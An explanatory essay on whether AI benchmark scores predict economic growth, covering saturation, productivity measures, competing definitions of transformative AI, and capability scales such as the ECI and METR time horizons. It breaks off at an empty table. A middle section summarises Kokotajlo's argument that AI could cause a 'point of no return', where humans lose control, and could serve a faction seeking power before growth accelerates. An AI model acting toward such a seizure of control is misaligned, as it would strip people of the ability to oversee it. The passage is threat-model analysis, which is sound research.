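# Do AI benchmark scores predict economic impact, and what would "transformative AI" have to mean for them to do so?

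## What does it mean for a benchmark to predict economic impact?

In the past few years, AI models have gone from low to near-perfect scores on many of the tests that researchers built to be hard for them. National statistics on output and productivity have moved far less. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on overall U.S. productivity growth to be small so far.

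Experts disagree widely about how much AI will increase economic growth. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) compares two forecasts. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to raise national output by roughly 0.9–1.6% in total over ten years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could enable growth of 10–20% every year. Whether benchmark scores can help decide between such forecasts depends on what the benchmarks measure, what the economic statistics measure, and how the two are related.

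### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most of the models discussed here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made up of questions from specialists in many academic fields. One question describes a small paired bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. The answer is a number, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. When the benchmark launched in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set.

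A correct answer shows that the model can recall or work out an obscure fact. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but warn that it would not by itself show that a model can carry out research.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models score so high that their scores no longer tell them apart. The *Nature* version of the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that harder questions were needed because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical definition of saturation, in which the top scores must be both too close together to distinguish reliably and near the highest score that the test seems to allow.

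To measure the closeness, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language benchmarks by the gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it approaches 1 as the gap disappears. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors. A high index may mean that models have mastered the task, or that the test has too few questions or too little depth to separate models that still differ.

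A saturated benchmark is less useful for forecasting because a score stuck near its ceiling cannot rise along with anything else. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argues in the group's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that such a test still reduces uncertainty about what models can do. But most benchmarks now last only months. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the podcast's participants single out for its durability, lasted about two years. Anyone comparing scores with a decade of economic data therefore has to combine results from a series of different tests.

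### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) explains in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* that the total excludes goods and services that producers use up in production. This prevents double counting. If a law firm pays for an AI subscription, the payment counts towards the AI company's output, but statisticians subtract it from the law firm's, so GDP rises only if clients end up with more or better legal services. An AI company's revenue is therefore a poor measure of its contribution to GDP. GDP also uses market value, as BEA's *What is GDP?* (2020) points out, and a chatbot's free help has no market price.

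Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together, capital being the equipment, buildings and software that producers use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three imaginary trench-digging firms. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers also dig a mile a day, using an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but the two firms have the same TFP because their combined inputs cost the same. Carlos has the same number of workers and the same machine as Bob, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day, so its TFP is higher. Better management or more skilled operators might explain the difference.

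According to BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, growth in labour productivity is roughly the sum of TFP growth, capital's share of costs times the growth in capital per hour worked, and a term for changes in the workforce's skills and experience. If capital's share is one-third, capital per hour grows by 3%, TFP grows by 1% and skills stay the same, labour productivity grows by 2%. A boom in data centres can thus raise labour productivity before AI has made anyone's work more efficient.

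Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's economic performance from its benchmark performance in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. They point out that in the early years of generative AI, developers raised benchmark scores mainly by using larger models, more computing power and more data. This produced more output from more input, but productivity in the economist's sense requires getting more output from the same spending.

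A one-time gain in output also differs from a lasting rise in its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), uses the light bulb as an example of a one-time gain. Productivity growth rose while the bulb was spreading and fell back once nearly everyone had one, but output per hour was permanently higher. The electric dynamo had longer-lived effects on growth because people kept improving it and inventing new uses for it. The microscope did too, because it made research itself more efficient.

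Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output. Output that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2% and under four at 20%. After 35 years of 20% growth, output would be nearly 600 times as large. US labour productivity has grown by slightly more than 2% a year since 1947, according to BLS. Across the G7 countries, it grew by an average of 0.6% a year in 2014–23, according to an OECD figure quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). At 0.6%, doubling takes about 116 years.

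Acemoglu forecasts a total increase in output of at most 1.6% over ten years, while Amodei forecasts annual growth of 10% to 20%. These forecasts are further apart than they look, because ten years of growth would multiply output by 2.6 at 10% and by 6.2 at 20%.

A one-time gain can look like faster growth for a long time. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and normally grows at 2% a year. If a new technology adds a one-time 10%, spread over a decade, output after ten years is 134.1. If the technology instead raises growth permanently to 3%, output after ten years is 134.4, which is too close to tell apart from the totals. After fifty years, output is 296 with the one-time gain and 438 with the faster growth.

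### The chain from score to growth

Several steps separate a test result from any of these statistics:

score → capability → useful work on a task → a whole job → use across firms → national output → growth rate

A score is evidence of capability, meaning what a model can do under given conditions, only if the result carries over to tasks outside the test, and it may not. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" to describe developers who prioritize high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

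Capability then has to turn into useful work, which usually involves people. Merali (2025) observes in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* that most economic benchmarks grade what a model produces in isolation. In an office, a worker writes the request, checks the answer and fixes it. When people use AI on single tasks, most controlled studies find gains of 20–60% and most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15–30%, according to a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

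A job consists of tasks linked by context and responsibility, so a model that succeeds at the separate tasks may still fail at the job. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on a trial of six models doing work that Epoch's own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

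Even a model that could do the work has no effect on output until firms use it. Wan and colleagues simulated workers with access to a chatbot and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. Economists call this potential "exposure", and it doesn't guarantee a gain in productivity. Actual use of Anthropic's model, Claude, was low for 79% of the tasks on which the simulation showed large savings. It is also uncertain how many firms use AI. Baily and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey that found about 17% did in March 2026, and a McKinsey survey that found 88% did a few months earlier. Much of the difference is probably because the Census Bureau surveys a representative set of firms, few of them large, while McKinsey's respondents come heavily from big corporations.

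How much AI raises national output depends on what firms do with the time it saves and on how much of the economy the affected work makes up. A firm may produce more, or it may produce the same amount with fewer people, who add to output again only once they find other work. Benchmarks also cover the economy unevenly. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that topics such as mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

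Because these steps multiply, large gains at the start of the chain can become small ones at the end. Suppose AI saves 30% of the time on certain tasks, those tasks fill a fifth of all working hours, and half of the people who do them use AI. AI then saves 3% of all hours worked. Even if all of that time goes into additional output, output rises once, by about 3%. The growth rate stays higher only if such gains keep coming, either because models and their uses keep improving or because AI speeds up research.

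### Order, size, timing and threshold

The claim that benchmarks predict economic impact can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence. It may mean that models with higher scores are more useful (order), that a given gain in score brings a given gain in output (size), that scores can be used to estimate when the effects will arrive (timing), or that reaching some score would give warning of a change of growth regime, a lasting shift to much faster growth (threshold).

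The most modest claim is that benchmark scores put models in the same order as their economic results, which may be all a firm needs to know when choosing between two models. Researchers can test this by giving people different models and checking whether the ranking by results matches the ranking by score. Even if the rankings match, the models may have very little economic value. For example, the two leading models in Epoch's trial could be the best of the six and still fall short of what an employee has to do. Wan and colleagues make the related point that benchmarks in general show differences between models more than the value the models could create.

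Predicting the size of an economic impact requires something like a conversion rate between benchmark points and output. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90. They might raise their users' output by 1%, 2% and 3%, or by 1%, 2% and 40%. The scores rank the models correctly in both cases, but in the second, a forecaster who had seen only the first two models would be badly wrong about the third. A rise from 40% to 60% may be worth little if someone still has to check every answer, while a rise from 97% to 99.5% may be worth a great deal if it makes checking unnecessary. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that scoring six out of ten when someone else scores four does not make you 50% better at maths. Epoch AI nonetheless hopes that a point on its index might one day translate into an amount of revenue. That would be more useful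 than a ranking alone, though revenue is still quite different from GDP.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), a post on the blog Windows On Theory, gives a reason to hope that benchmarks can predict timing. Models do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, a gap the post calls a "messiness tax". The gap may be a constant factor, so that a model that can handle tasks of a certain length on a test can handle tasks a fixed fraction as long in practice. If the fraction is one-eighth and the length that models can handle doubles every six months, practical ability will always trail the benchmark by three doublings, or eighteen months. A forecaster who knew the fraction could then use the scores to predict when models will gain a practical ability.

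But this gives a date for what models can do in practice, and firms then need more time to reorganise around it. In *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) expect a sustained effect on productivity but say it will take a long time. Carollo and colleagues also think large and persistent effects are likely, but say their size and timing are considerably uncertain. Neither group derives a date from benchmark scores.

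Epoch AI's candidate for the threshold sense is a comprehensive set of tests of whether AI can do AI research and development. High scores could be a leading indicator of runaway improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. That improvement would still have to pass through the rest of the chain before it changed economic growth. The tests could give a useful warning even if they could not forecast next year's GDP, because national statistics might take more than a decade to distinguish a one-time gain from permanently faster growth. Researchers can study order and size with models that people already use, but they cannot check this warning against experience, because no economy has yet gone through a change of growth regime caused by AI.

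## What would AI have to do to count as transformative?

Economists and AI researchers often use "transformative AI" to mean AI that could move the economy into a new growth regime, but they disagree on how to define it. Some define it by its effects on the world, some by a minimum rate of economic growth, and others by what the AI can do. The definition determines whether a benchmark could ever show that transformative AI has arrived.

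### Definitions by effect

The best-known definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much AI might matter compared with the other causes it could fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) asked whether AI could match the most significant developments in history. His short definition of transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution.

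This definition mentions no technical ability. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry contrasts the term with "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Those terms refer to abilities, while "transformative AI" refers to effects on humanity's well-being, whether through the economy, state power or international security. Karnofsky meant his term to be less restrictive, so an AI that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. But an AI that matched people at everything would not meet the short definition if nobody ever used it.

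Karnofsky thought the short definition left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
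- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

The condition about jobs and wages concerns only ability, so AI can meet it before any employer uses it. The condition about scientists requires both an ability and a judgment that people can make only much later. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter one too. That is an economic forecast, and anyone who infers faster growth from a test of ability has to make a similar one.

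In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reports that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it and tended to underestimate the size of the change it described. He suspected that this was partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

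Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that an impact on this scale might by then be more or less "locked in" but not yet have happened. Transformative AI in this sense could therefore exist for years while all six measures continued their earlier trends.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, responded to the confusion by dividing the term into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which even a motivated group with the necessary knowledge and resources could not undo. Narrowly transformative AI could change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The middle level, called simply transformative AI, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a key sign of it would be a widespread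 rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could cause an extreme shift in the measures of human progress, as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's short definition matches the radical level, so comparing AI to electricity is a much weaker claim than his.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level by AI's potential for impact, because nobody can be certain in advance what a system will lead to. They also doubt that any single technology has ever caused a radical transformation on its own. Historians do not widely agree that even the steam engine, the obvious candidate, was so important by itself. Radical transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other features of society.

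No test can certify that an AI is transformative under a definition of this kind. A developer can publish a benchmark score on the day it releases a model, but the effects come later and depend on firms, governments and other inventions. Scores might still correlate with the effects, but researchers would have to discover that, and they have no earlier case of transformative AI to study.

### How slow the industrial revolution was

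Economic growth during the industrial revolution was slow, so the standard "comparable to the industrial revolution" doesn't necessarily require very fast growth. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per head grew by only about half a percent a year, or less, between 1760 and 1830. At half a percent a year, output per head would rise by about 42% over seventy years. That annual rate is no faster than the recent growth of labour productivity, a slightly different measure, in the G7 countries, which isn't generally considered revolutionary.

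The world economy took even longer to respond. World output took hundreds of years to double until around 1700, and 20–30 years by 1900, according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). If the doubling time fell from 300 years to 30, growth became about ten times faster over a period of up to two centuries.

Unlike earlier periods of prosperity, the industrial revolution produced growth that kept going. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes it as a "phase transition" after which the old parameters no longer held. An observer in 1800 with perfect statistics would have seen modest growth and could not have known from the figures alone that it would last.

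"Comparable to" is therefore a weak test until someone specifies what to compare. If the standard is Britain's growth rate at the time, AI would only have to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. If it is the acceleration in growth, a tenfold increase today would raise world growth from about 3% a year to 30%. If it is the eventual change in people's lives, which Muehlhauser's charts show, the evidence may take generations to appear.

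Some later writers add a requirement of speed to Karnofsky's short definition. A 2024 draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, restates his definition with the condition that the transition happens over a much shorter period. The three also helped organise a public statement in July 2026 that, according to Forbes (2026), warns that AI could drive a transformation larger than the industrial revolution "over a vastly shorter time frame". Requiring speed makes the standard much harder to meet but easier to check, since national statistics could show a change of that size within a decade.

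### Definitions by growth rate

Other definitions replace the historical comparison with a number. The later version of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that increases total factor productivity growth by at least three to five times historical averages, as Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports on his blog. The paper suggests AI might do this by making new products and production processes possible, making cognitive work abundant, or giving rise to new kinds of organisation.

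Davidson's threshold is higher. He calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by 30% a year, which would double it every two to three years. He links this to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year. To illustrate the pace, Davidson notes that Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify. At ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four.

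These thresholds are so far apart that a forecaster could be right about transformative AI by the first and badly wrong by the second. If AI raised TFP growth from 1% a year to between 3% and 5%, TFP would be 34–63% higher after ten years than at the start. Ten years of growth at 30% a year would make world output nearly fourteen times as large.

The thresholds also measure different things. An investment boom or a growing population could push world output towards Davidson's threshold without raising TFP.

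The same forecast can count as transformative under one definition and not another. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% growth a year would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but most of that range is below Cotra's threshold and all of it is below Davidson's. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as having "transformative effects" in a scenario where US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, half of what Davidson's definition requires.

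*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a definition that does not require faster growth. Industrialised countries have long had fairly steady growth in output per head, and labour has received a fairly stable share of income. AI may be transformative in this sense if it breaks either pattern. It would count if it moved a large part of national income from workers to the owners of capital while growth stayed the same.

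The main advantage of a growth threshold over a comparison with the eighteenth century is that statisticians can check whether growth has reached it, though only afterwards. They also have to show that AI caused the growth and that it was more than a brief rebound, and their figures leave out some of what AI produces, such as free services. Researchers could plot benchmark scores against growth rates, but every point so far would lie far below the threshold, so any forecast would have to assume that the relationship holds well beyond the data.

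Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) quotes a version of Cotra's definition that AI could meet before growth speeds up. It describes software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere they could do so profitably. AI could be transformative in this sense while the world economy was still growing at 3%, provided that slow adoption was all that held growth back. But growth statistics can't settle whether AI meets this definition, so someone has to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every profitable use were already in place.

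### Kokotajlo's objection to world output

Kokotajlo prefers Cotra's version to waiting until world output doubles in a year, but he thinks economic growth is the wrong measure in either case. He wants to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but they might depend on different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. He therefore sees no reason to expect the two to happen at the same time, and some reasons to expect the point of no return first.

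One reason is cost, since AI probably has to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive, but it might be enough to make someone the power behind a political faction. Another reason is speed. Companies need years to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. AI might also improve so fast that a far more dangerous generation would exist before firms had put an earlier one to wide use. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between.

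He also offers European colonization as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on its trend since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He thinks people outside Europe had already lost most of their power to change the outcome before any growth statistic would have alarmed them.

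A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged this precedent in a discussion of the post, arguing that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the leading countries. British population figures gave a growth rate of 0.14% a year, which the commenter considered very fast by the standards of earlier history. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while the usual rough estimates put the actual increase closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better yardstick than world output, and conceded that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had thought.

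A second reply, about the delays, comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thinks AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each generation widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. If he is right, faster growth in output would provide some warning.

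Their disagreement is mostly about how fast firms can put AI to use compared with how fast developers can improve it. Competition and cheap software favour Christiano's side, while regulation favours Kokotajlo's. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a post on an online forum, discusses the possibility that governments will keep even very capable AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine. In slides the Bank of England published in 2026, Korinek also puts rapid economic growth last among the symptoms of an AI take-off, after rapid scientific progress, a fall in the value of cognitive work and self-replicating robots.

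The objection is strong against using growth as a warning sign, but much weaker against using it to measure economic impact, because output is what an economic forecast is about. A benchmark might be a good warning sign of a point of no return and still be useless for forecasting GDP, or the reverse.

### Definitions by ability and the problem of circularity

A definition by ability would let researchers test for transformative AI directly. Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages is an early example. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, uses a similar threshold but also requires that AI actually transform society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. The investor Vinod Khosla defines it as AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, a definition Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss in their 2024 draft. That comes to 64% of all tasks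 if all jobs are the same size and AI can do nothing in the remaining ones.

Any such percentage depends on which tasks make up the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. By that measure, tractors, looms and washing machines would already count as transformative. Growth never became explosive because the change took two centuries and people moved on to new tasks as the old ones disappeared. A definition can fix the set of tasks by choosing a date. Karnofsky uses the jobs of 2016. Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2022. But fixing the tasks does not determine how fast the economy will grow once AI can do them.

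A definition can make benchmarks look more predictive than they are. A benchmark could sample the tasks behind half of the world's wages in 2016 and have a model do them without help, at the price of human labour. A model that passed would come close to meeting Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. The score would not have predicted transformative AI in any interesting sense, because the designers would have built the definition into the test. The link would be only partly true by definition, since the sample might be unrepresentative or the model might do worse in an actual job than on the test.

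"Transformative AI" can be defined by ability, as AI that can do most paid work, or by effect, as AI that brings about a change like the industrial revolution. Someone who uses both definitions might conclude that a model will bring about such a change because it can do most paid work, but that follows only if AI with that ability would have that effect. Whether it would is the original economic question, which neither definition answers.

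In the economic models that Trammell and Korinek review, fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically. But full automation requires much more than automating most paid work, and any tasks left unautomated can hold back everything else. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a paper in which the economist Ben Jones finds that, even with unlimited intelligence, research would still be held up by the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people willing to adopt the results. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than superhuman performance on a few.

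Defining transformative AI by its effects is circular. "Transformative AI will transform the economy" becomes true by definition, and it gives no reason to think that any particular AI will do so. For a conference they organised on the subject in 2025, Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by asking economists to assume a certain ability and work out the consequences. They used Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. "Transformative" here refers to the assumed ability, and its economic effects are an open question. Their research agenda, however, defines the term by TFP growth, so readers of their work have to check which meaning is in use.

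### The AI of late 2026

Existing AI comes closer to meeting some of these definitions than others. Epoch AI's trial showed that even the leading models still can't do everything an employee has to do. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, even though measured use of AI has grown rapidly. In their model, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 only in the extreme scenario.

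Productivity growth is also far from the thresholds. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, considers a lasting rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. This would make GDP per head 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been, which the group calls substantial but hardly unprecedented. Productivity growth would rise by about half, whereas the TFP definition requires at least a tripling. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) notes that the recent acceleration in productivity growth began while AI investment was still quite small, though AI may be contributing to it now.

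| Definition | Type | Does the AI of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short definition | Effect | Unclear; the transition may not be visible yet |
| Karnofsky, work of scientists | Ability and effect | Unclear; credit for the resulting technology would come later |
| Karnofsky, majority of jobs or wages | Ability | Probably not |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow level | Potential effect | Probably yes |
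| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Potential effect | Unclear; plausible potential, but no established productivity boom |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | Potential effect | Unclear |
| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, TFP growth | Growth rate | No |
| Davidson, 30% annual growth | Growth rate | No |
| Cotra, tenfold growth if fully used | Growth rate and ability | Unclear; depends on an estimate of full adoption |
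| Trammell and Korinek, break in growth or labour share | Effect | Growth, no; labour share, unclear |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, half of useful work | Ability and effect | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues, country of geniuses | Ability | Probably not |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition requires only the potential for irreversible change, and they already thought that wider use of the AI of their time could irreversibly change policing, privacy or warfare. The "probably yes" is therefore not much of an achievement for recent models. Because potential is enough, it is also hard to rule out that these models meet the higher levels.

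Cotra's definition is unclear for a different reason. To apply it, an economist would have to know how much today's models would add to growth if every firm used them wherever it was profitable. Modest gains in the current statistics could reflect a small effect that is nearly complete or a large one that has barely begun. A tenfold acceleration from today's models would be surprising, given how they did in Epoch's trial, but economists cannot rule it out from the 2026 growth figures.

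The uncertainty in Karnofsky's short definition comes from the comparison it makes. If AI raised annual productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points, as in EIG's example, the increase alone would exceed the whole growth rate of British output per head during the industrial revolution. It would still be far smaller than the change Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had in mind, unless it turned out to be the beginning of such a change.

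## What does a benchmark score measure, and how much is a ten-point gain worth?

To connect benchmark scores to any of these definitions, a forecaster has to know what a higher score means. A score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a model at 60% has answered twice as many correctly as a model at 30%. But forecasters care about the ability behind the answers, and a ten-point gain may take a small or a large improvement in that ability, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

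### Order and distance

Measurement theorists classify scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the usual classification to AI. An ordinal scale, such as a leaderboard, gives only an order, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also gives meaningful distances, so only its zero and its unit can be changed. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, and this remains true after converting to Fahrenheit.

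Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 88% on the same test. The gains are 20 and 18 points, so progress seems to have slowed slightly. Statisticians often convert percentages into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In log-odds the three models score 0, 0.85 and 1.99, and the second gain is about a third larger than the first. The choice between these scales doesn't affect the order of the models, but it does affect whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down.

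Whether benchmark scores form an interval scale matters for predicting the size of economic effects, but not their order. A rule such as "ten more points on the test add 1% to output" needs an interval scale because it treats all ten-point gains as equal.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to build a scale on which distances mean something. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

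score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

If α is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. Going from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% is three. The value of a ten-point gain depends on the starting score. It is worth 0.4 units between 50% and 60%, 0.8 between 80% and 90%, and 2.5 between 89% and 99%. On a benchmark twice as steep, each of these gains would be worth half as much.

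The researchers observe only the scores, so they use a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks allow the researchers to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. For example, if one model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, the hard one is three units more difficult. A later model that scores 88% on the hard benchmark must be three units more capable than the first, even if nobody tested it on the easy one.

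The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point gain on the ECI is half the gap between those two models.

Ratios between scores are meaningless on such a scale because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the current numbers, but it was 46% above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original ones. Comparisons of the gaps between scores stay the same if the zero or unit changes, and many uses need only those comparisons. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services on a similar scale, notes that the choice of zero and unit does not affect its result.

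Epoch AI's *FAQ* goes further and calls the scale linear, so in theory a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. But when Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many people found the earlier step more striking. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

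The more basic problem is that the spacing comes from the assumed curve. Replace C with K = e^C and D with H = e^D, and the formula becomes:

score = K^α / (K^α + H^α)

This version predicts the same scores for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one version over the other. But it changes the distances. The step from 50% to 88% was twice as large as the step from 27% to 50% with a steepness of 1, and it is ten times as large when measured in K.

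Even without this change of units, the logistic curve is not the only one that fits the data well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the logistic curve. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 99% takes about 2.6 times as large a gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%, but on the straight line it takes about half as large a gain.

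The order of the models is much more robust. *Messier* (2026) builds a capability scale from a different collection of benchmark results than the ECI uses, so it compares only how the two scales rank 74 models. The rankings have a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures AI capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes. GPT-4 therefore has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a professional engineer about four minutes, however long the model itself needs.

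METR's collection has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. Several engineers attempted each task, typically about four, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead. METR then had each model attempt the tasks repeatedly and fitted this curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b describe the model. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b), which doubles whenever a/b rises by one.

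This is the ECI's logistic curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The logarithm of the time horizon therefore corresponds to C, and the time horizon itself corresponds to K. If a/b rises by the same amount every year, a chart of a/b shows a straight line and one of the time horizon shows exponential growth, although both describe the same test results.

Ho and colleagues found that they could convert the measure C into a time horizon fairly well. The time horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58), and this formula explains 85% of the variation between models.

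| Model | Capability (C) | Time horizon implied by the conversion |
|---|---|---|
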